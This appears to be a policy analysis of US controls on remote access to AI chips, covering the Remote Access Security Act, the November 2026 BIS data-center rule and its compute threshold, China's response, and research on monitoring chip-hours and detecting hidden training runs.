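The House and Senate bills also differ on the use of finished models online. Somebody in Beijing who sends questions to an American chatbot is using American chips over a network, so the House definition could probably cover that use if the Secretary made the necessary finding. BIS might then be able to require licenses for the kind of access that developers use for distillation. The Senate bill wouldn't cover an ordinary chatbot account, because it applies only to "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents basic computing resources and chooses what to run on them.

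### Where the bill stands

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 2683 by 51 votes to none, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that 39 members did not vote and that the House used a fast procedure requiring a two-thirds majority.

The Senate received the House bill the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee, according to BillTrack50. Both bills were still in that committee in June, and neither has become law. The Senate could have passed the House bill quickly by unanimous consent, which Baker McKenzie thought possible in January, but a single senator can block unanimous consent.

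The remaining chance this year is the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, had agreed to attach three export-control bills to it. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips like the B200 to China for at least 18 months. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had covered a plan to add three measures. The bills appear to be the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips.

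Senator Jim Banks has since said that the defense bill also contains export-control legislation from Senator Dave McCormick, the lead sponsor of S. 3519. But IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) does not identify that legislation, which may or may not concern remote access. If Congress doesn't pass the Remote Access Security Act in some form by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

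### Is renting as good as owning?

Supporters of the bill argue that a Chinese developer gets the same benefit from renting a chip as from owning one. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued that if the government can prohibit the export of a technology, it should also be able to control remote access to it. Representative Josh Gottheimer said in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) that adversaries should not escape the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy".

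This argument is strong for training. A buyer of chips gets installed capacity, but a model's quality depends much more on cumulative compute, which is close to what cloud companies sell by the chip-hour. Renting H100s at $2 an hour each for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $140 million. Buying the 29,000 H100s needed to finish it in 100 days would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each, not including a building or electricity. A developer that needs only one such run is better off renting, and it keeps the weights whether it rents or buys.

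A developer that runs a finished model for millions of people needs chips every day for as long as the service lasts. A provider that rents out the chips can close the developer's account in minutes, whereas a government can't recover chips that have already been sold to China. Opponents of a rental control argue that Chinese companies should be allowed to rent, because they would remain dependent on equipment that others control and American companies would earn the revenue.

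A data center operator can also see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. BIS has no comparable information about chips inside a Chinese company's own building. But the operator may not know which program is running or who is behind an account, and monitoring more closely raises privacy problems for every other customer.

These are better arguments for licensing rentals than for leaving them unregulated. A provider's ability to cut off a customer helps the government only if the government can order the cutoff, and before November 2026 it usually could not. Even with that power, a cutoff is too late if the customer has already downloaded its model weights.

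The commercial objection is that customers will go elsewhere. A Chinese developer that can't rent Nvidia chips has more reason to rent Huawei's and adapt its software to them, which helps Huawei improve its products. How much this matters depends on whether Chinese chipmakers can supply enough good chips. They would gain Chinese customers anyway, because Beijing is already pressing companies to buy from them.

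The House bill also creates a commercial problem because it covers customers from every country. A bank in Frankfurt might hesitate to rely on an American cloud if BIS could later require a license for its account. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing cloud access while a license application is pending. The Senate bill covers a shorter list of customers, which would avoid most of this problem. Its sponsors also want the Commerce Department to report on privacy and compliance costs.

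Wise, a trade lawyer at the firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the bill could seriously disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have based on the existing rule for nearly twenty years. This risk is a reason to give them time to adapt, but it doesn't show that the rule was right for AI chips.

Gottheimer's own bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026 with Representative John Moolenaar, takes a lighter approach. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would help honest providers that notice suspicious activity, but providers that profit from a customer's suspected misuse would have little reason to report it.

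### Two ways to regulate a rental

A government can regulate a customer's access to a chip, or it can regulate the chip's export based on what the exporter knows about its future use.

Congress would have to pass a new statute before BIS could require a license for remote access itself under export control law. BIS could withdraw its 2009 opinion at any time, but the 2018 act would still define an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the country, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A customer who runs a program on somebody else's chip does neither. Senator McCormick gave this as the reason for the bill, saying BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on chips they access remotely.

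That is slightly overstated, since the limits on what Americans may do for weapons programs and military intelligence already cover some rentals. Presidents can also use emergency powers, which the Commerce Department relied on in January 2024 when it proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. But neither gives BIS a permanent, general power to license access.

Under existing law, BIS can regulate the export of a chip whose use is known, and it did so long before the AI controls. In 2009, one of its license exceptions let companies ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. An inquirer told BIS that a cloud assigns work to whichever machines are free, so nobody could tell which computer a particular customer was using. BIS agreed that the condition did not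 apply in such cases, so anyone could easily avoid it by putting the computers in a cloud.

In January 2026 BIS again attached remote-use conditions to hardware, this time to H200s going to China. In a November 2026 rule, it used the same authority to require licenses for chips bound for certain data centers that serve Chinese companies.

This approach works only if a chip crosses a border or its use or user changes in a foreign country. If an American company buys H100s in California for its own data center in Virginia, it exports nothing, and the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer doesn't cover changes of use inside the United States. A control on chip exports therefore doesn't cover a Chinese developer that rents those chips for ordinary commercial work. Congress would have to pass something like the Remote Access Security Act before BIS could require a license for that rental.

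## What does the November 2026 remote-access rule control?

The rule BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply AI chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, another D:5 country or Macau. It also requires a license to supply AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever their customers are.

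According to a BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This is unusual, since BIS normally writes its own regulations. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order, but covers the same kinds of chips as before.

The rule is "interim final", which means it applies at once while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that BIS issued the 132-page text without the usual notice and comment, a route that agencies often reserve for emergencies. The route is ordinary for export controls, which the 2018 act exempts from the normal procedure, and BIS issued both the October 2022 chip rule and the AI Diffusion Rule the same way.

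### Which items, and what must the supplier know?

The data center control is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and related software and technology, but not 3A090.c, the entry for separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Many AI servers have an encryption code such as 5A002 because they contain encryption. The section also covers equipment whose encryption code ends in ".z", which means that it reaches the performance of 3A090 or 4A090.

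Section 744.24 does not cover chips below 3A090, such as the H20. A data center in Malaysia could therefore apparently install 10,000 H20s for a Chinese customer without needing a license under that section, even though their combined speed would be about twice the new threshold.

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data center of the kind described. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability is enough. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells the servers to an operator in Malaysia. If the operator tells the server maker that a company in Hangzhou has reserved 5,000 of the chips, the server maker needs a license. Nvidia needs one for its own sale only if it also knew about the tenant.

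A test like this can give suppliers a reason not to ask about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security tries to prevent that by requiring data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the D:5 countries or Macau. In 2009 it told cloud providers they had no duty to ask about nationality. The new duty is easier for a data center operator to meet than for a server maker. A server maker can find out who is buying its servers, but has to rely on the buyer's word about who will rent them in two years.

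### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS calls the amount of computing that triggers the control a "significant volume". The threshold is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which measures the combined maximum speed of the chips rather than the total amount of computing they do.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them are just under the threshold and 758 are just over it. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $23 million. The conversion into operations is short, because TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length:

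12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, 16-bit operations per second

At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day and 9.5 × 10^24 a year. They would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights.

Here is the same calculation for two newer Nvidia chips, using the company's published dense speeds. The B300 is the chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks.

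| | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of each chip | 15,832 | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips at the threshold | about 758 | about 333 | 200 |
| 16-bit operations per day | 2.6 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit operations per year | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Time to reach 10^26 with 16-bit arithmetic | 10.6 years | 10.6 years | 15.9 years |
| Time to reach 10^26 at the chip's lowest precision | 5.3 years (8-bit) | 2.6 years (4-bit) | 2.6 years (4-bit) |

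The H100 and B200 columns match for 16-bit work because those chips have the same TPP at 16 bits as at their lower precisions. The B300 has a TPP of 60,000 at 4 bits, where it performs 15,000 trillion operations per second, but only 40,000 at 16 bits, where it performs 2,500 trillion. The higher figure counts, so an operator reaches the threshold with fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and a customer who trains with 16-bit arithmetic gets a third less computing from them than from B200s with the same aggregate TPP. The last row of the table is an optimistic estimate because it assumes that a developer could do the whole training run at the lowest precision and still keep the chips 40 percent busy.

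The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, nearly 40 times as many as the rule allows a data center to provide without a license. The threshold is also less than half of what a single buyer could have ordered each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders.

A cluster of 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1-Zero would have taken less than six days on those 757 chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, or about 32 million TPP, so a foreign data center that rented it a cluster that size today would be well over the limit.

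The threshold doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented, so 758 H100s count the same for a day as for a year. A rental above the threshold can therefore provide far less computation than one below it. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for four hours is at 13 times the threshold and gets about 5.7 × 10^22 operations. One that rents 757 for a year is under the threshold and gets about 9.4 × 10^24, roughly 165 times as many.

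Counting capacity is practical because a supplier has to decide whether it needs a license on the day it ships the chips. By then it may well know how many chips the customer has reserved, but nobody knows how many hours the customer will use them. A threshold based on cumulative compute would be closer to what matters for a model, but a server maker could not apply it at the time of shipment.

### Linked data centers

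The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. Without this provision, an operator could spread 7,500 H100s across ten buildings and stay under the limit in each one.

The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese and other D:5 customers from the rest. It also names the threshold and the method of aggregation, both of which are open to dispute, as key subjects for public comment.

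One likely disagreement is over whether an operator must add its customers' use together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers once to computing power provided to "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If an operator adds up all its customers from the D:5 countries and Macau, two Chinese companies with 400 H100s each are enough to cross the threshold. If it counts each customer separately, it could serve ten companies with 700 H100s each without crossing it. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate these customers as a group fits the first reading better, and an operator that relied on the second would take a considerable risk.

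The threshold is harder to apply to shared pools. A cloud provider may have 5,000 H100s that it assigns to customers by the hour. If its Chinese customers use 300 on average but 900 on a busy afternoon, the provider is under the threshold when measured by average use but over it when measured by peak use. Peak use would better reflect capacity, but a single afternoon could then determine the provider's legal position.

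A customer can also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies. None would provide enough computing to cross the threshold, and none would necessarily know about the other nine. The customer could not easily train one large model this way, because training requires fast connections between the chips. But the customer could run ten separate experiments or use the chips to answer its users' questions.

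### Whose computing counts?

The control applies to computing provided "to or for" a company if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The data center's location doesn't matter for this test, although some early coverage, including Johnson's, described the rule as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

The same headquarters test has applied to sales of AI chips since November 2023. It works better than a test based on place of incorporation, because Alibaba, Tencent and many other Chinese internet companies have parent companies registered in the Cayman Islands. On a literal reading, it also covers some companies that few people would call Chinese, such as a German carmaker's subsidiary with its own headquarters in Shanghai.

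If a Singaporean reseller rents 2,000 H100s from a Malaysian data center and passes the access on to a company in Beijing, the data center is still indirectly providing computing power for the Beijing company. The words "or for" probably also cover an operator that trains a model for a customer and delivers only the result.

The test is weaker against companies that move. The section doesn't apply to a developer whose founders and engineers come from China if its headquarters and ultimate parent are in Singapore. BIS also asks companies to look into ownership and control, which may reveal a customer's hidden parent company in China. A Chinese investor with a small stake would not by itself change where the customer is headquartered.

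### Changes of use and the missing minimum

Section 744.24 covers later reexports and in-country transfers as well as the original export. According to Morrison Foerster, these include a switch from a permitted use to providing access above the threshold, even if the party holding the chips took no part in the original export. A rule limited to the original sale would soon lose its effect, because most data centers change customers during the life of their chips.

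Suppose a Malaysian company bought 3,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks. In 2027 it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Under the rule, the Malaysian company needs an American license before it starts the service. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the data center's owner or operator, or any other party making the transfer, to get the license.

The *de minimis* exemption normally covers foreign-made products with little controlled American content. Reexporters and others who transfer the chips also can't use it when there is knowledge of a prohibited end use anywhere in the supply chain. Lawyers call this a "see-through" rule because the controlled chip stays controlled inside a larger foreign product. The change probably matters little for ordinary AI servers, since the chips make up most of a server's price. It could matter more for a prefabricated data center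 that comes with its own power supply and cooling.

### The exception for recommender systems

The rule does not require a license when the computing is for a "commercial recommender system", such as those online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". China's government, by contrast, put recommendation algorithms on its own list of restricted technologies in 2020.

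The exception is valuable to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which need very large numbers of chips to rank videos and products for customers around the world. It also lets BIS avoid a dispute over services that many people use daily and that have no obvious connection to weapons.

The exception depends on what program is running, which is the hardest thing for a supplier to know. The same B200 can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. The two kinds of work have also become more alike, as companies build recommender systems with the transformer designs they use for language models. If a customer moves 5,000 chips from recommendations to training a chatbot, the operator would presumably need a license for the new use, but it may not notice the change. The exception therefore gives Chinese internet companies a lawful reason to rent large clusters abroad,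 and leaves the operator responsible for how those companies use them.

### Contracts that already exist

A data center that was already providing this much computing to companies from the D:5 countries or Macau before the rule's publication has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. After that, it will "face future export restrictions". Chips already on their way to a buyer have a separate 30-day grace period, with conditions.

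In its summary, BIS threatens the future chip supply of an operator that misses the deadline, but doesn't say that the operator will have broken the law. This may be because the chips are already in place and the service began before the rule existed, which makes it hard to point to any new export or change of use that could need a license. The threat is still strong for an operator that has to replace its chips every few years. It would be much weaker for one that had bought all the chips it wanted and planned to run them until they wore out.

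### How will BIS review applications?

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case. By contrast, the January 2026 rule sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips to a Chinese company's own site in a third country (Federal Register, 2026).

A Beijing company that wants to own 5,000 H200s in Malaysia will probably not get them. If a Malaysian company applies to buy the same chips and rent them all to the Beijing company, officials will consider the application on its merits. The Beijing company would have the same installed capacity under either arrangement.

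It arguably makes sense to treat Malaysian and Chinese owners differently, because a Malaysian owner can cut off its tenant's access and a Chinese owner won't cut off its own. But the distinction also gives Chinese companies a reason to rent from a local owner, and BIS will have to judge whether that owner is really independent.

When BIS reviews a license application case by case, it can attach conditions that go beyond the rule's own threshold. For example, a license could allow 2,000 chips for six months, or require the operator to report how much the customer used them. A limit on both chips and time would come closer to controlling cumulative compute than anything in § 744.24.

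### The five countries

By contrast, the requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is an item-based control that applies to transfers within these countries as well as shipments to them. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold does not apply. A hospital in São Paulo that orders one server with eight H100s may need a license for it, even if the hospital has never had a Chinese customer.

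BIS chose these countries for their "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. That power is probably necessary, since smugglers can move their business to a country that isn't on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that they could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. The bureau could also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports.

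Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement for the five countries, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. So does a German company building in Singapore, although it could buy the same chips for a site in Frankfurt without applying to BIS.

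BIS can justify the exemption for American companies by arguing that they have more to lose if they break American law. The exemption also gives them a clear commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centers. But they are still subject to § 744.24. An American company in Malaysia that wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Shanghai faces the same end-use control as its Malaysian competitor.

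### Does the rule control the chip or the access?

Legally, the rule controls the chip, so the party that supplies the chip or changes its use has to get the license, not the customer in Shanghai. If no export, reexport or transfer takes place, § 744.24 requires no license, however much computing the customer uses.

For data centers abroad, this distinction matters less than it seems because of the provision on changes of use. An operator in Malaysia must get permission before it starts renting a large amount of compute to a Chinese company, which is nearly the same as needing a license to provide access.

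BIS says that an in-country transfer includes a change in end use, and that serving a Chinese developer is a different end use from serving a bank. An operator could object that nothing has been transferred, because it still owns the chips and still uses them to rent out computing power. BIS's reading is plausible, but it defines "transfer" very broadly. Operators will find it hard to challenge in court, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual kind of judicial review.

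The rule has almost no effect on access to data centers inside the United States. BIS says in its introduction that the control covers data centers "wherever located", but elsewhere it refers to "overseas" data centers. In most cases, the rule's legal triggers exclude data centers in the United States, because a shipment of chips from Taiwan to Virginia is an import, and a sale or change of use within the United States is neither an export nor an in-country transfer. On 4 December, two weeks after the rule took effect, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) pointed out that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

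Oddly, a Chinese company that wants 5,000 H100s for ordinary commercial work can rent them in Virginia without a license, but a data center in Malaysia needs a license to offer the same service. BIS has better access to the Virginia site, which makes monitoring somewhat easier but does not prevent the company from training a model there. The phrase "wherever located" might still matter if an operator links an American site to a foreign one, because the chips at both could then count toward the threshold for new shipments to the foreign site.

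### Were earlier rentals legal?

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also uses the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that gave remote access to companies from the D:5 countries and Macau. This matters to suppliers because they could face penalties for sales they had believed were lawful.

The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 favor the suppliers, and Wiley reads them that way in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS guidance from earlier in 2026 also favors them. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarizes the guidance as saying that genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the EAR did not have to stop using the chips they had.

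The same guidance may give BIS an argument, because it restates the older requirement as applying to chips "for" entities headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. If a small company in Malaysia bought 10,000 chips with a Chinese developer's money, installed them in a building designed for that developer and had no other customers, BIS could argue that the chips were for the developer from the start and that the company was not a genuine operator. That case would be much weaker against a large cloud provider that rented the same developer 5 percent of its chips.

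BIS probably did not think that all of these deployments already needed licenses, since it would then have had little need for a new rule. It also describes the new control as a "logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the existing controls did not cover ordinary rentals.

### China's response

China's government objected the day after BIS released the text. Its Ministry of Commerce said that Washington had interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*,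 2026). Neither statement named a specific countermeasure. The warning came days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. When a Malaysian data center rents Taiwanese-made chips to a company in Shanghai, the United States is regulating a contract between two foreign companies. It claims jurisdiction because the chips were made with American technology. China has made similar claims. In October 2025 it announced license requirements for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce. Countermeasures of this kind would hurt American companies most.

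### The first commercial effects

Suppliers reacted before BIS had time to decide many applications. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), an AFP story, cites a late-November Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) adds that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply.

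The reported halt goes further than the rule, which requires licenses but doesn't ban sales. It may be a pause while the companies set up their checks. For now, it affects local buyers that have no Chinese customers.

Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in the region that they can't deliver servers already on order, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. Some operators that had signed Chinese tenants are also reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These reports are second-hand and come from the first two weeks, but they are consistent with each other. The attempted sales suggest that these operators don't expect to get licenses easily.

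Selling may also be complicated, because a sale from one Malaysian company to another is an in-country transfer, which now needs its own license unless the buyer qualifies for the American exemption. American cloud companies are therefore the easiest to sell to, and they may be able to bargain for low prices.

### The case for the rule

BIS answers its critics mainly by saying that the rule adds little to existing policy. The United States had already refused to let Chinese companies buy the best chips for their own data centers abroad, and BIS says remote computing through third countries must not become a way around those restrictions. Supporters of remote-access controls in Congress had made the same argument for their own bill. BIS also says it still wants companies around the world to use American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

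The argument is convincing, though limited. It made little sense to stop a company from buying 10,000 chips in Malaysia while letting it rent the same 10,000 there. The threshold and the recommender exception also partly answer the complaint about normal trade, since a Chinese retailer that uses only a few hundred chips, or uses them only to recommend products, can carry on as before.

It is less convincing on the five countries, where many buyers have no connection with China, so BIS has to rely on the risk of diversion as its justification. The license requirement will be justified there only if officials can quickly tell honest buyers from dishonest ones. The argument from consistency also counts against the rule's treatment of American data centers, because if renting is as good as buying, that is true in Virginia as well as in Malaysia.

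## Can sustained use of compute be monitored?

Sustained use of compute can be monitored only in part. A cloud provider knows how many hours each customer has rented its chips, and anyone with that figure can estimate the customer's cumulative compute to within a factor of about four. Finding out what the chips were used for is harder. No company or agency has records of everything a large developer computes, because the information is spread across businesses that have little reason to share it.

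### Who can see what

| | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | How many chips it shipped, which model, and to which buyer | Where resold chips went and whether they are running |
| Data center operator | How much power each tenant uses and how many machines it has | What the machines are doing and for whom |
| Cloud provider | The account holder, the chips assigned and the hours billed | Which program is running and who is behind a reseller's account |
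| Government | What companies put in license applications, export filings and required reports | Hours of use, utilisation, and changes that nobody reports |

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which resell them inside servers. After that, Nvidia may hear about a particular chip only if its owner asks for a repair or signs up for a monitoring service.

A data center operator that rents space to other companies for their machines can still measure how much electricity those machines use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling. Ten thousand of them would use about 14 megawatts when busy and much less when idle. An inspector with the electricity bills could tell that a supposedly unused cluster had been running for months, though not who had used it.

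Cloud providers are in the best position to monitor sustained use of compute, because they charge by the chip-hour and need accurate records to bill customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) builds on this, proposing that compute providers serve as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" of AI rules. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) quotes that phrase as its starting point. But some customers rent whole machines and install their own software, so the provider can see little more than the bill, the power readings and the volume of network traffic.

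BIS receives license applications that describe how a buyer intends to use the chips, but it gets no routine reports of chip-hours from the data centers that later use them.

### From chip-hours to operations

A regulator with a provider's billing records could estimate cumulative compute like this:

cumulative compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Suppose a customer's invoices add up to 4 million H100 chip-hours, for example 4,000 chips for about six weeks. At $2 an hour, the bill would be $8 million. The hours are probably accurate, but the regulator has to guess how many of them went on failed runs, tests and waiting. It also has to guess whether the customer used 16-bit arithmetic or 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100, and what share of their peak speed the chips achieved, perhaps anywhere from 25 to 40 percent.

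| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of billed hours spent on the main job | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Peak speed (operations per second) | 9.89 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 9.89 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 1.98 × 10^15 (8-bit) |
| Utilisation | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Cumulative compute (operations) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations falls between them, so no one could tell from the invoices alone whether the customer had crossed it.

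DeepSeek's V3 is a useful test of estimating operations from chip-hours, because the company published both the 2.8 million chip-hours it used and the details needed to calculate the total, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A regulator who assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would have calculated 4.0 × 10^24, a fifth too high. But DeepSeek did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. A regulator who knew this and still assumed 40 percent utilisation would have calculated 8.0 × 10^24, more than twice the true figure.

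Readings from the chips would narrow the range of estimates, but the "GPU utilization" figure on a standard Nvidia dashboard can mislead. It is the share of time during which the chip was running anything at all, so a chip can show 100 percent while performing a third of the operations it is capable of. To estimate operations, a provider needs readings of how busy the arithmetic units are, and it may not collect those readings.

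A rule could avoid most of this uncertainty by counting chip-hours multiplied by TPP instead of operations. The 4 million H100-hours equal about 63 billion TPP-hours, and the provider's records contain both numbers needed for that calculation. This measure gives the most that a customer could have computed, so a limit based on it would penalize developers whose chips spend a lot of time waiting. That drawback seems acceptable because nobody would have to estimate how much the chips were actually used.

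### What one provider's records leave out

Several companies can stand between a chip and the person using it. An investment fund may own the chips and lease them to an operator in Johor, which rents them to a cloud company in Singapore, which sells computing hours to a reseller with customers in Shenzhen. Each company knows its own customer. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks at the cloud company would identify the reseller, but not the reseller's customers unless the reseller also keeps records and shares them.

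A developer can also split its computing among several providers. If it performs 10^26 operations in a year and divides them equally among five providers, each handles 2 × 10^25, and a duty to report customers above 10^26 would not apply. To find the total, someone would have to combine the providers' records and match accounts that may be in different names. As with the threshold in the November 2026 rule, splitting works better for separate experiments or generating training data than for one large training run. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist (2025), who argue that regulators could detect divided training runs, but point out that this only works if each provider can recognise training on its own machines.

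Providers also have good reasons not to inspect what their customers run. Banks and hospitals rent computers on the understanding that nobody will read their data. Some recent chips support "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Requiring providers to inspect programs would weaken a protection that many customers pay for.

It is also hard to decide when to start and stop counting compute. Ten years ago a developer finished training a model before putting it to use. Now a developer may train a base model for three months, spend months more on reinforcement learning, use the result to write data for the next model, and update the version that customers use every few weeks. A company that rents 5,000 chips all year might do all of these on the same day. Its provider can total the chip-hours for the year but can't easily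 tell which were used for a particular model. Counting all the compute a customer uses over a fixed period is simpler.

### Telling training from use

Many proposed AI rules restrict training but not the use of finished models. To enforce such a rule without reading anyone's code, an inspector needs an outward sign that distinguishes training from use. The extra work of adjusting the weights during training affects how a chip uses power and memory, and three studies from 2026 tried to detect it.

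Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, to identify AI training. They took the readings once a second while running 162 different jobs on nine models of chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Without access to the code or data, their program correctly separated training from other work 98.2 percent of the time, and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

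They then tried to fool the program over five rounds, disguising training with 20 families of techniques and retraining the program after each round. When they tested it on a family of disguises it had not been trained on, it usually still caught most of the training. It did worst against disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program, catching 43 to 87 percent. It did best on jobs that used several chips, catching at least 99.6 percent. That is encouraging for monitoring large developers, but the largest test used eight chips, and a large developer uses tens of thousands.

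The chip's owner controls the software that reports these readings and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold for an untrusted owner only if the chip has protected hardware that signs the readings. This is less of a problem for a cloud provider monitoring its own customers, because the customers don't control the underlying machine.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether an external sensor can identify the work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models, in training and in use, and 25 kinds of other work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, use and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

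They also made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. The program caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them, even when it had no examples of that method. Under the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule to detect when the chip updates the weights.

Disguising the training also slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, depending on the method and the model. At the upper end, a developer would need more than three times as many chip-hours to do the same training, and those hours would appear on a bill. So a count of chip-hours is a useful second check when a program that classifies the work fails.

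*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a way to check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared. An inspector first records the current in the chip's power cable while it does the declared work. The monitor then flags any current that doesn't match, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. On 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. When Kimpson ran it continuously for a day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

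The monitor depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If the inspector leaves out some of the work the operator does, the monitor raises constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. But the monitor can fail to detect training, without any sign of a problem, if the operator corrupts the recordings. Kimpson also used a model with only 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the models that regulators care about.

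The rate of false alarms may matter more than the rate of detection. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, ten thousand chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although the true number could be several times higher or lower because the rate is based on a single alarm. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06 percent, about 300 of 10,000 chips doing permitted work would appear to be training at any given time. Since large training runs use many chips at once, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when hundreds of connected chips raised one together. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large cluster.

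Another practical drawback of external probes is that, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, an inspector would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence at the site. An American regulator might get that in Virginia, but it is hard to imagine China allowing it in Guizhou.

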